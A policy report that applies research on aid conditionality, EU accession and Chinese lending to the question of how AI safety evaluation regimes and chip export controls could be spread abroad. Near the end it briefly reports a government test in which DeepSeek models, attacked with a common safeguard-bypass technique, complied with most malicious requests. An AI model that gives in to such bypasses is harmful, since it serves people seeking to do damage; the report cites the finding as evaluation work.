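# Lessons from aid conditionality for getting AI safety standards adopted abroad

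## What conditional aid is, and what AI safety standards would ask of other countries

Aid conditionality means making a benefit depend on the recipient adopting a policy or rule. The benefit is usually a loan or grant, but it can also be market access or membership of an organisation. Donor governments and international lenders have set such conditions for four decades, and researchers have studied the results. Some reforms lasted, many were adopted only on paper, and some provoked resistance.

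The same kind of bargain is now conceivable for artificial intelligence. Most of the firms and public bodies that check the most capable AI models for severe dangers are in a fairly small group of mostly Western countries. Some of these countries' governments would like other states to adopt the checks. They also control things those states want, above all advanced chips and access to the strongest models, and could supply them on condition that the checks are adopted. Nobody has much experience of setting such conditions for AI, but aid donors have a great deal of experience of setting them in other areas.

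### How conditions on aid work

In this report, the promoter is the state or body that wants a standard adopted abroad, and the target is the state it asks to adopt the standard. *The Evolution of Aid Conditionality* (Guillaumont, Boussichas and Dsouza 2023) reviews two decades of research on aid conditionality for Sweden's Expert Group for Aid Studies. It cites a definition from the political scientist Koch, in which one actor tries to change another's behaviour by using material incentives to alter its costs and benefits. It also cites the economists Bourguignon and Gunning, who point out that conditionality presupposes that the two sides want different things. A target that already wanted the standard as much as the promoter did would not need an incentive to adopt it.

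Conditions differ in their timing. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) generally requires some steps before it approves a loan, such as ending price controls. Once the programme is running, it sets further targets that the country must meet for the programme to continue, such as a ceiling on government borrowing. Economists call these conditions "ex ante" and "ex post", but the labels are ambiguous. Some authors use "ex ante" for money paid in return for a promise of reform, and "ex post" for money that goes only to governments that have already reformed, a policy usually called selectivity.

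Conditions can also work by reward or by sanction. In 2007 the European Commission brought in a governance incentive tranche, which enlarged the aid budget of countries that made real efforts at reform. The Cotonou Agreement, the EU's treaty with African, Caribbean and Pacific states, supplies the contrasting case: it tied cooperation to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the EU has enforced conditions of this sort mainly by suspending aid or imposing sanctions. Cotonou is also an example of a political condition, one about how a state governs. The IMF's borrowing ceiling is an economic one. (Accession to the EU, where a candidate reforms first and joins afterwards, combines a reward with both sorts of demand.)

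A donor can pay for a measure, such as a new law, or for a result, such as more children finishing school, and this distinction also matters for AI. The Commission has favoured paying for results so that the government can choose how to achieve them. Guillaumont and colleagues found that donors seldom do this, because it is hard to carry out.

Conditional aid developed with structural adjustment in the 1980s, when the IMF and the World Bank lent to countries in financial trouble if their governments agreed to change their economic policies. According to *What Should Be Done about Conditionality?* (Boussichas, Guillaumont and Guillaumont Jeanneney, 2024), the dispute over conditionality was fiercest in the 1980s and 1990s, as these programmes multiplied. In the 1990s, after the Cold War, donors added political conditions on human rights and democracy.

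Criticism then pushed donors towards softer language. In 2005 they signed a declaration in Paris that made the recipient's own choice of policies central to effective aid, and a forum in Busan reaffirmed its principles in 2011. Devpolicy (2017), an Australian blog on aid policy, described a "new" conditionality in which donors back reforms the government has already chosen, often by paying directly into its budget. It also reported continuing disagreement about whether this was new. FERDI, the French research foundation that published the 2024 paper, thinks donors never fully applied the Paris principles and that a changed political environment has since undermined conditionality. New lenders such as China are part of that change.

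In recent years donors have been more open about using aid to serve their own interests. Some give aid more readily to countries that support their foreign policy, or in exchange for agreements to limit migration. Dreher, Lang and Reinsberg (2024), in *Aid effectiveness and donor motives*, concluded from a survey of the research that aid has a moderate effect on economic development at best, but that it can buy political concessions. This may be the most encouraging part of the record for promoters of AI standards. It applies only partly to them, though, because a concession such as a vote in an international body is a single visible act, while testing AI models goes on for years, mostly out of sight.

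Climate policy looks like a closer parallel, since everyone benefits from lower emissions, as they would from safer AI. But donors have hardly used climate conditions, and Guillaumont and colleagues found no evidence on whether these work. Of the older kinds of condition, they judge the effect of economic conditions on structural reform to be rather negative, and find the evidence on political conditions ambiguous.

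### What the Seoul commitments contain

Frontier AI safety commitments are developers' public promises to assess their most capable models for severe risks and to act when a model reaches set thresholds. The best-known set, from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, had sixteen signatories when the UK government first published it (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). On 7 February 2025 the government added four more, which the news service MLex (2025) identified as Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese firms, MiniMax and 01.ai.

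The full text, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs. Signatories promise to assess risks across a model's life, including before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promise to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, and to monitor how close a model is to crossing one. They must explain how they will keep risks below the thresholds, including how they will protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief could copy to run it. In the extreme case, if they cannot keep risks below the thresholds, they promise not to develop or deploy the model at all. The remaining paragraphs cover investment in better methods, clear internal responsibilities, publication, and how outsiders take part in the assessment. Each firm was to publish a safety framework covering all this by the next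 summit, held in France in February 2025.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the core of these frameworks "if-then commitments", meaning that if a test shows a given capability, a given response follows. For example, the version of Anthropic's policy current in late 2025 required stronger safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

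*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that twelve signatories had published frameworks by December 2025. All twelve frameworks contained safeguards for deployment and some provision for accountability. Nine set capability thresholds and only eight stated conditions for halting development, although both are central to the Seoul text. The remaining eight signatories had not published frameworks. They included all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), as well as Western firms. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that France's Mistral had published nothing and that IBM had only summarised its existing practices.

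Publishing a framework is a low bar. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. It gave low scores and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study of earlier voluntary pledges in which companies did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights.

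By the summer of 2026 the leading firms had backed away from their hardest promise, which was to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of seven experts grades nine companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided that pledge. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The same firms had published fuller frameworks in the meantime.

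AI companies have continued to make new pledges. In September 2026 six American firms signed a White House "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which covers internal controls and independent audits but reportedly has no enforcement mechanism (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December the six agreed to have an internal monitoring team, an external auditor and a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). These pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Several of the same companies also accepted the ten Dumfries House Principles in early December (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

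Laws have begun to replace some voluntary commitments. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains similar guidance. Anyone promoting safety standards abroad could therefore propose either voluntary commitments or a statute. A foreign government could reasonably ask which one is meant, especially if the proposal comes from the US federal government, which requires neither.

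### Evaluation regimes and safety institutes

An evaluation regime is the set of rules, bodies and tests used to check AI models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed recent proposals for international regimes, most of which share the same parts. A threshold, usually the amount of computation used in training, determines which models to check; the EU's AI Act sets it at 10^25 arithmetic operations. Models above the threshold are tested for abilities such as cyberattack, deception or help with weapons. Auditors examine the developer's security and management as well as the model. Somebody verifies that the parties are following the rules, and in the stricter proposals somebody can stop a model that fails.

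The tests are immature. A small change in a prompt's wording can change a result considerably, and nobody can list in advance every way a model might do harm. Britain's own institute says that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also report the researcher Righetti's argument that a model unable to do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, while one that can answer the biology questions will not necessarily help a novice make a weapon. A condition can therefore sensibly ask a government to promise that developers will run agreed tests and report the results, but not that the models will be safe.

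A government AI safety institute often runs or oversees the tests. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) borrows a definition of these institutes as "safety-focused, state-backed, technocratic, domestic institutions". They employ technical staff inside government, evaluate models, do research, help to write standards and work with their counterparts abroad. By August 2024 Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada had one. South Korea has since set one up, and its work with OpenAI depends on the company's agreement. In June 2026 the two signed a memorandum to prepare a global framework for evaluating AI security and to develop an assessment suited to the Korean language and Korean society, as IANS reported in *S. Korea Forges AI Security Alliance with OpenAI* (2026).

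### Firms make the promises, but conditions fall on states

The Seoul signatories are organisations, most of them companies, but conditionality is aimed at governments. A promoter that wants a foreign developer to test its models therefore has to get the developer's government to adopt a rule, and then get the developer to follow it. Aid donors have faced this problem in programmes where a finance ministry signed the agreement and somebody else had to carry out the reform.

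Governments also made promises at Seoul, but looser ones. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records that ten countries and the EU affirmed their dedication to cooperation. A day later, ministers from 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, which the Dutch government (2026) published on 10 November, is more specific. Nine states, including Bahrain and Sierra Leone, signed it alongside nine companies, but the United States and China did not. The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publish the non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and to draw on the existing network of institutes, now called the International Network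 for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The Seoul commitments give a role to only some governments. Firms are to take account of evaluations by their "home governments" and share sensitive information with them, and a firm's home government is defined as that of the country where it has its headquarters. A country that only hosts the data centre, or only uses the model in its hospitals and banks, has no such role. What a promoter of safety standards could ask of a country therefore depends on that country's position in the production of AI, and three positions matter.

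Some states have firms that build frontier models. China is the most important outside the West, and South Korea and the United Arab Emirates also have firms that signed the Seoul commitments. A promoter could ask such a state for a law like California's, outside testing before release, protection of model weights and reports of serious incidents. These requests apply directly to the models, but they may slow down companies that the government regards as national assets.

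A compute host is a country with large data centres full of advanced AI chips, whether or not its own firms build frontier models. Chips are physical and come from a concentrated supply chain, so they are easier to count and withhold than software. A host could register its large clusters, report training runs above a threshold, identify the customers behind those runs and admit inspectors. The categories overlap, and the United Arab Emirates also belongs in this one.

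Most countries mainly use models built elsewhere and have no frontier developer to regulate. They can still limit public-service purchases to evaluated models, report incidents, and contribute tests in languages that developers neglect. Sierra Leone's signature in Paris makes sense as a commitment of this kind. Such a state can comply easily, but its compliance alone does little to change how developers train frontier models.

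### The argument in five premises

The case for conditional access is simple to put. A promoter offers chips, models, finance or membership in return for an evaluation regime; the target accepts; developers and operators become more careful. There is no doubt that governments can shut off the benefit. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, under export-control rules. For the bargain to spread safety standards, though, five things have to be true:

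1. Leverage: the promoter's offer is worth more to the target than the best alternative, by a clear margin.
2. Credibility: the target believes that the benefit will follow if it complies, and that the promoter will withhold it otherwise.
3. Ownership: the domestic costs are bearable, and someone in the government or in society wants the rule for reasons of their own.
4. Practice: adoption changes what people do. The alternative is paper compliance, a law or agency without the conduct it is meant to produce. Development scholars call one form of this isomorphic mimicry.
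5. No costly backlash: the pressure does not itself cause resistance that leaves the norm weaker than if the promoter had kept quiet.

Leverage, credibility and practice can each fail separately. If the promoter lacks leverage or credibility, the target country refuses the conditions, and everyone can see it. If the failure is in practice, the target accepts the conditions and the promoter pays, but the target doesn't change what it does, and it may take years for anyone to notice.

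### A simple decision rule

Economists have modelled conditional aid as a strategic game between donor and recipient, in works such as *Samaritans, Rotten Kids and Policy Conditionality* and Jakob Svensson's 2000 article on when aid policy is credible. The rule below is this reference's own simplification of such models, which keeps the target's basic calculation and leaves out most of the other detail.

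Let R be the value of the reward to the target, and A the value of the alternative it takes when the promoter does not pay. C is the domestic cost of complying. The chance of payment is q1 if the target complies and q0 if it does not. A target that complies can expect q1 × R + (1 − q1) × A − C. One that refuses can expect q0 × R + (1 − q0) × A. Subtract the second expression from the first, and the target complies when

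(q1 − q0) × (R − A) > C.

The first bracket measures credibility, or how much compliance changes the chance of payment. The second measures leverage. Throughout, R = 100, C = 30 and q1 = 0.9. These values are illustrative, not estimates.

| Situation | q0 | A | Gain from complying, before the cost | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm threat, no alternative | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | complies |
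| Firm threat, good alternative | 0.1 | 70 | 0.8 × 30 = 24 | refuses |
| Weak threat, no alternative | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | refuses |
| Middling threat, middling alternative | 0.4 | 50 | 0.5 × 50 = 25 | refuses |

Neither weakness in the bottom row would make the offer fail on its own. With q0 = 0.4 and no alternative, the gain is 50, and with A = 50 and a firm threat, it is 40. Both are well above the cost. But two moderate weaknesses can make an offer fail when combined, because the brackets are multiplied together.

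A larger reward works better against a rival's offer than against a weak threat. To beat the alternative worth 70, the promoter only has to raise R from 100 to a little over 107.5, provided the rival does not raise its own offer. To make up for the weak threat, the promoter has to raise R above 150, because the target expects to collect most of any increase whether it complies or not.

C can be negative when a government already wants the rule, in which case it would have adopted the rule without the reward. A condition can also lower C. Guillaumont and colleagues cite interviews in small island states where governments accepted conditions on reforms they favoured but found politically risky, so that they could blame the donor. Backlash raises C, because a rule that voters see as a foreign demand is harder for a government to adopt than the same rule proposed at home.

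The rule also assumes that the promoter can tell whether the target has complied. Suppose the target passes a law and opens an institute but changes nothing else, and the promoter, unable to tell, pays with a probability of 0.8. Even for a target with no alternative, real compliance then raises the probability of payment by only 0.1, a gain of 10 against a cost of 30. A promoter could easily be in that position with frameworks as vague as those that Stelling and colleagues scored.

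## Leverage: whether the target can get the same benefit elsewhere

Leverage is the gap R − A in the rule above, so even a large offer can give the promoter little leverage. If a government values the promoter's offer at 100 and a rival's at 90, the gap is only 10. An offer worth 50 to a government with no alternative leaves a gap of 50, which is five times as large.

Egypt's experience in 2011 shows that the size of an offer can be a misleading measure of its value. After the fall of President Hosni Mubarak, the IMF and the World Bank agreed to lend Egypt $3 billion if it made its public finances more transparent and targeted its subsidies better. Hernandez (2015) recounts in *Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?* that Egypt rejected the loan. Qatar and Saudi Arabia then offered a $1 billion grant with no conditions, which Egypt accepted. Egypt would have had to repay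 the loan but not the grant, so the smaller sum may even have been worth more.

A rival's offer can be worse than the promoter's and still stop the target from complying. With the reward of 100, the cost of 30 and the firm threat from the earlier examples, the target complies only if R − A is more than 30 / 0.8 = 37.5, so it will refuse if its alternative is worth more than 62.5. Chinese chips and AI models can be clearly worse than American ones and still be good enough for a target to refuse American conditions.

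### Leverage and linkage

The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way use "leverage" more broadly, to mean a government's vulnerability to Western pressure for democracy. Their book *Competitive Authoritarianism* (2010) follows 35 regimes that held real but unfair elections after the Cold War. In their account, Western leverage is weaker where the country's economy is large, where Western governments want something else from the country, such as oil or military help, and where another power is willing to back the government.

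Levitsky and Way distinguish leverage from linkage, the density of a country's ties to the West. Linkage includes trade, investment, migration, foreign study, media and contacts between civic groups. Most regimes with dense ties democratised, including some, such as Mexico's, over which the West had less leverage. Where leverage was high and ties were thin, as in much of Africa, outside pressure often secured an election but little else. Levitsky and Way argue that dense ties made abuses known abroad quickly and gave people at home something to lose from isolation. But countries near the United States or the EU also tend to have denser ties, so the effect of linkage is hard to separate from that of geography.

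For AI, the distinction matters most in countries that host data centres. A country whose engineers work for foreign cloud companies and whose universities publish with foreign laboratories has many people with reasons to maintain those relationships. A country that has only received chips may be just as dependent on the supplier, but fewer people there would notice or object if an evaluation regime stopped working.

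### What rival lenders did to conditions

The end of the Cold War quickly removed the Soviet Union as a rival lender in Africa. Dunning (2004), in *Conditioning the Effects of Aid*, reanalysed a study that had found a small positive effect of aid on democracy in sub-Saharan Africa between 1975 and 1997, and found the effect only in the years after the Cold War. Soviet competition had affected both brackets of the rule. It raised A, because a government that lost Western aid could turn to Moscow. It also raised q0, the chance of being paid without complying, because Western donors put their geopolitical aims ahead of democratic reform. Dunning's argument rests mainly on the second effect.

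Sarah Bermeo's *Aid Is Not Oil* (2015) found a similar divide in data for 1973 to 2010. On average, aid was associated with a lower chance of democratic change only during the Cold War. Strategically important non-democratic governments could still use aid to block change afterwards, so losing a rival patron did not weaken every recipient. Neither study can fully separate the effect of the Soviet collapse from that of the debt crises and mass protests that also shook African governments in those years.

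China's growth as a lender let researchers study the opposite case, in which a rival arrives. Hernandez used data on 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013 to explain the average number of conditions in each World Bank project. In the results section of the 2015 working paper, conditions fall by 16% when Chinese aid rises by one log point, or multiplies by about 2.7. The abstract of the journal version, Hernandez (2017), reports 15% fewer conditions for every percentage-point increase in Chinese aid, which would be an enormous effect, but the unit appears to be wrong.

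Even this smaller effect is somewhat fragile. It was statistically significant in three of the four versions of the model covering the whole period. It appeared only in low-income countries, although Hernandez had expected richer borrowers to bargain harder. The measure is also crude because it weights every condition equally, however demanding.

Later work has not settled whether Chinese aid affects World Bank conditions. Maroof's *Assessing the Impact of China's Aid on the World Bank Conditionality* separated the legal conditions for payment by the Bank from the benchmarks that track a project's progress, and found that China was challenging the Bank's way of providing aid, particularly to African countries. Clarke and Dolan (2020) found no effect of Chinese bilateral aid on how strict the Bank's conditions were.

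McLean's *Negotiating over Transparency* offers a way to reconcile these results. Chinese aid gives a government bargaining power only if the World Bank believes the government could switch to it. McLean gauges this by how much Chinese aid the country already receives and how closely its foreign policy matches China's. Countries that scored higher on these measures accepted fewer conditions overall, and fewer in politically sensitive areas such as access to justice and government accountability. McLean argues that governments fight hardest against conditions that threaten their hold on power.

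This is mildly encouraging for AI. Complying with a rule that developers must test whether their models can help people make biological weapons takes time and money, but it does not obviously endanger a ruling party. Outside inspection of a system that the police or the army uses could threaten the party's hold on power.

A rival can also weaken a condition after the target has accepted it. McLean cites work by Li (2017) and Watkins (2022) in which recipients with a Chinese alternative had less reason to comply with Western donors' conditions. But Girod and Tobin (2016) found that governments are likely to comply when compliance makes their country more attractive to foreign investors. A promoter with a serious rival should therefore expect a weaker agreement and more trouble enforcing it, unless compliance brings the target another benefit.

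### When the alternative replaces only part of the offer

Chinese finance has often been an incomplete substitute for Western lending, but Hernandez describes a case in which a government chose it instead. As Angola's civil war ended in 2002, the IMF and the World Bank planned to help pay for reconstruction if the government liberalised markets, became more transparent and stopped using oil as collateral for short-term loans. China offered a $2 billion loan backed by oil, repayable over 17 years at 1.5 percentage points above the benchmark rate. Angola took the loan and refused the Western programme. By 2010 China had committed about $14.5 billion.

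The Democratic Republic of the Congo negotiated a much larger deal in 2008, worth $9.2 billion, or at least 90% of its GDP. A group of Chinese companies would have received mining rights in return for building infrastructure. But signing would have disqualified the country from large-scale debt relief from the World Bank, the IMF and Western donors. The government cut the deal to $3 billion and removed the mining assets as collateral.

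Angola could replace what it gave up because China also offered money for rebuilding, but the Congo could not, because its Chinese deal offered no relief from its existing debts to others. Leverage therefore has to be worked out separately for each benefit. A promoter of AI standards has at least four benefits to offer, and the alternatives to them differ a great deal.

### Advanced chips

Chips are the strongest example of leverage. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest features. The United States controls much of what passes through this supply chain, partly through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to chips that companies make abroad with American technology. The rule's version for advanced computing still applies worldwide.

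Huawei is the main alternative supplier. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, estimated that it could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, mostly for customers in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis had calculated in April that a large Huawei system could outperform Nvidia's equivalent by using many more chips, but needed about 2.3 times as much electricity for each unit of computation. Both companies have since released newer products. A country with cheap power might accept higher electricity use if Huawei had chips to spare.

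The promoter can also make the alternative less attractive. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned companies about the legal risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips. Days later a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national project using 3,000 of the chips, and her office withdrew the statement the next day. Such threats lower A without raising R. They may also cause resentment, which is part of C in the rule.

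Smuggling weakens the promoter's leverage. A buyer who can get Nvidia chips through a front company has access to the same chips the promoter offers, though at a different price and with the risk of being caught.

### Cloud computing and the November 2026 rule

A company that cannot buy chips can rent them. Chinese firms have used data centres in Southeast Asia and Brazil to reach American chips that they could not import without a licence. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop this with an interim rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). (The text refers to AI as "super intelligence", or SI, as a presidential order requires.)

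The first part applies to data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that they will go to a data centre providing a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies to these companies' subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security will consider applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online retailers and social media companies use.

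Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on a chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, scores just under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. Linked data centres count together towards the threshold. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, or until mid-February 2027. The rule also covers later changes of use, so a data centre that already has its chips needs a licence to start serving Chinese customers.

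The second part requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The bureau says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government never enforced.

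These measures put pressure on the five countries. *US chip crackdown drags Southeast Asia, Brazil into AI fight* (Gibson, 2026) reports that spending on data centres in Southeast Asia is approaching $30 billion, and that Malaysia has about 40% of the region's planned capacity. Singapore has begun talks with the United States about "trusted access" for local companies, while Brazil says it is monitoring developments. Nigel Green, who runs the financial adviser deVere, expects most of the next round of projects to go to the countries that settle with Washington fastest, though this is one person's forecast, made within days of the announcement.

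These countries could instead use Alibaba, Tencent or Huawei, which all sell cloud services abroad. But a Chinese company already needed a licence to buy advanced American chips, wherever it put them, so a new Chinese data centre in Johor would have to rely mostly on Chinese chips or on older stock. Chinese cloud services are therefore about as good an alternative to American ones as Chinese chips are to American chips. A host that gives up its Chinese customers also loses the revenue they bring, which American customers may or may not replace.

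None of this is about AI safety yet. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as keeping firms from getting round existing restrictions through third countries. Morrison Foerster lists four changes, none of which concerns testing models. But data centres must find out who their customers are and who owns those customers, which would be useful in an evaluation regime. A host that can do this for Washington could also identify the company behind a very large training run.

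But leverage used for one purpose may not be available for another. Suppose a host has an alternative worth 40 and faces a firm threat, so complying gains it 0.8 × 60 = 48. It agrees to turn away Chinese customers, which costs it 30. If the promoter then makes the same chips depend on an evaluation regime costing another 25, the total cost is 55, more than the 48 the host gains, so it does better to refuse both demands. The promoter would have to drop one demand or offer more.

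### Closed frontier models

Access to the best closed models is a much weaker offer. These models run on servers controlled by their developers or approved cloud providers, so a company or its government can cut off a customer quickly. But by late 2026 anyone can download Chinese models that trail the best American ones by some months, and nobody can withdraw a copy that is already running on someone else's machines.

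A ministry that wants to translate documents or answer questions about benefits may not care if its model is a few months behind the best ones. In November 2025, AI Singapore, a national programme, chose Alibaba's Qwen as the base for a new version of its Southeast Asian language model, after building earlier versions on other models, including Meta's Llama. Singapore is wealthy and has good access to American technology, so it had other options. American and European developers publish downloadable models too, and each good one reduces the value of access to a closed model.

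The alternative has drawbacks. A large downloadable model takes staff to run and needs advanced chips to run well, which gives the chip supplier some of the leverage that the model's developer lacks. The lag also matters a great deal for some purposes. A government looking for flaws in its own software, for example, wants a model at least as good as the attacker's. A promoter might therefore get something in return for early access to a model with strong cyber abilities. But the promoter's advantage would shrink as downloadable models caught up, while the target would have to maintain its evaluation regime for years.

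### Entry to a large market

The fourth benefit needs no agreement with a foreign government. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread when companies follow them worldwide in order to sell in Europe. Bradford gives five conditions for this: the market must be large, the regulator must be capable, it must be willing to set strict rules, the regulated activity must be hard to move elsewhere, and keeping a separate product for other markets must be impractical or too costly.

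Only some AI rules meet the last condition. A chatbot can show a label to users in France and leave it out in Indonesia. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release is harder to confine to one region, because the same model usually serves them all. If a developer fixes a problem during training, every customer benefits. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung wrote before the EU adopted its AI Act, judged that parts of the regime were likely to spread in this way.

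No other market can give a company access to European customers, but the company can decide to do without them. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. A Chinese developer that earns most of its money at home gives up even less by staying out. Market access works best as leverage with companies that already sell heavily in Europe, and most frontier developers of that kind are American. Making access conditional on testing could still protect users in countries that negotiated nothing, because they would be using a model the developer had tested for Europe.

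### Whether restriction preserves leverage or uses it up

Supporters of tight controls start from the unusual concentration of the chip supply. An African government that disliked the World Bank's terms could borrow elsewhere, because money is the same whoever provides it. Advanced chips are harder to replace, because rivals need years and enormous sums to learn to make them. On this view, loopholes are the main danger to leverage. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar says the best chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

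Chinese firms used the loophole to rent American chips in Malaysia, which suggests that Huawei's chips were not a full substitute. If they had been, the firms would have had much less reason to rent American ones.

Critics reply that every restriction increases the reward for finding a way around it. Gibson reports Green's observation that companies found another route each time the United States tightened access. Restrictions also guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers, because buyers who cannot get Nvidia's products must use domestic ones and help to improve them. Restrictions probably reduce linkage too, since firms that lose access to foreign suppliers and research partners have less reason to care what those partners think of their safety practices.

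Restriction can also make AI less safe if it moves users to models with weaker safeguards. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models used for comparison. A promoter can still inspect a foreign model if its weights are published, as DeepSeek's were, which is how the American testers could run the study. But it cannot test such a model before release, require changes, or see what people use it for afterwards.

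It is also unclear how much of the shift restrictions caused. Downloadable models are cheap and easy to adapt, and AI Singapore chose one a year before the November rule. Many users would probably have moved to Chinese models anyway. The effect on chips is more plausible because a ban directly creates demand for a domestic product, but this effect matters less while Huawei has few chips to export.

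For the countries in between, such as Malaysia or Brazil, the promoter's advantage in chips looks large enough to bargain with for now. For Chinese developers, the promoter's leverage depends largely on whether the controls leave anything to bargain over. If Washington will refuse a licence whatever the developer does, q1 and q0 are both zero, and the developer gains nothing by complying, however much it wants the chips. Denial may still slow the developer down, but it gives the company no reason to test its models more carefully. Case-by-case review leaves room for a licence that depends on testing, while Moolenaar's position rules one out.

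## Credibility: whether promises and threats are believed

Even a large offer with no rival fails if the target thinks complying will not affect whether it gets the benefit. The target may doubt that the promoter will deliver the benefit if it complies (a low q1 in the decision rule), or it may expect to get the benefit without complying (a high q0).

A promoter can't easily make both its threats and its promises credible. If it hardly needs the target, the target will believe its threat to withhold the reward, because the promoter loses little by walking away. But the promoter also loses little by withholding the reward after the target reforms. The target usually has to move first, so it has already given up its bargaining leverage by the time the reward is due. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017) argue in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* that the EU's superior bargaining power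 strengthens its threats and weakens its promises.

A promoter can make its promise more believable by spending money and effort that it would lose by backing out. Schimmelfennig and Scholtz (2007), in *EU Democracy Promotion in the European Neighborhood*, describe accession talks this way, because the talks take years and force the EU to rearrange its own institutions and budget. At the time they wrote, the EU had not broken off accession talks with anyone since Charles de Gaulle vetoed Britain's entry in 1963. But the same investment makes it harder to turn away a candidate that stops reforming. Suppose it raises the chance that a candidate is rewarded if it reforms (q1) from 0.5 to 0.9, and the chance that it is rewarded if it doesn't (q0) from 0.1 to 0.5. The difference is still 0.4, so the promoter has given the candidate no more reason to reform.

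### The external incentives model

Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier developed the external incentives model to explain why countries adopt EU rules. It treats adoption as a bargain in which a government accepts the EU's conditions if it values the reward more than what it must give up to meet them. If the government fails to meet them, the EU normally withholds the reward but adds no punishment.

The reward should be large, material and soon. EU membership is worth more than an association agreement because it brings money and votes in EU institutions, and either is worth more than praise. A government facing an election in two years has little use for a reward that is ten years away.

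Conditions should be clear, because governments that don't know exactly what the EU wants tend to delay, do too little or do the wrong thing. Governments also benefit from regular feedback and from knowing which demands the EU will not drop.

The EU's threat and its promise should both be credible. Credibility depends on the EU's bargaining power, whether its members agree with one another, and whether it applies the same conditions over time and across countries. An outside power that offers something comparable on easier terms weakens the EU's conditions.

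Finally, the domestic burden of complying should be bearable. A government may fear losing an election or a coalition partner, groups with the power to block a reform may do so, and the state may lack the staff or money to carry it out. Political conditions tend to be harder for a government to accept than technical ones, because free elections and independent courts can remove it from office.

The decision rule already includes most of these factors. It accounts for clarity through the promoter's ability to tell who has complied. If a condition asks for "adequate" testing of AI models, almost any government can claim to have met it, which brings q1 and q0 closer together. Naming the tests, the size of model they apply to and the date for reporting results keeps the two values apart.

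### The candidates that joined in 2004 and 2007

The model worked best where Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier first applied it, in the ten formerly communist countries that joined the EU in 2004 and 2007. Before the EU offered membership, these countries adopted its rules selectively. In 1993, EU governments agreed in principle to admit them, and conditionality then became the main reason they adopted the rules. The burden on the government mattered most for political conditions, and clarity mattered most for technical rules.

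In 1997 the EU decided to open membership talks with only some of the candidates, which made both its promise to enlarge and its threat to exclude countries more believable. It left out Slovakia because of how the prime minister, Vladimír Mečiar, treated his opponents. The opposition emphasized the country's isolation in the 1998 election, after which Mečiar lost power, and Slovakia caught up and joined in 2004. The EU deserves only part of the credit, because Mečiar had many other critics.

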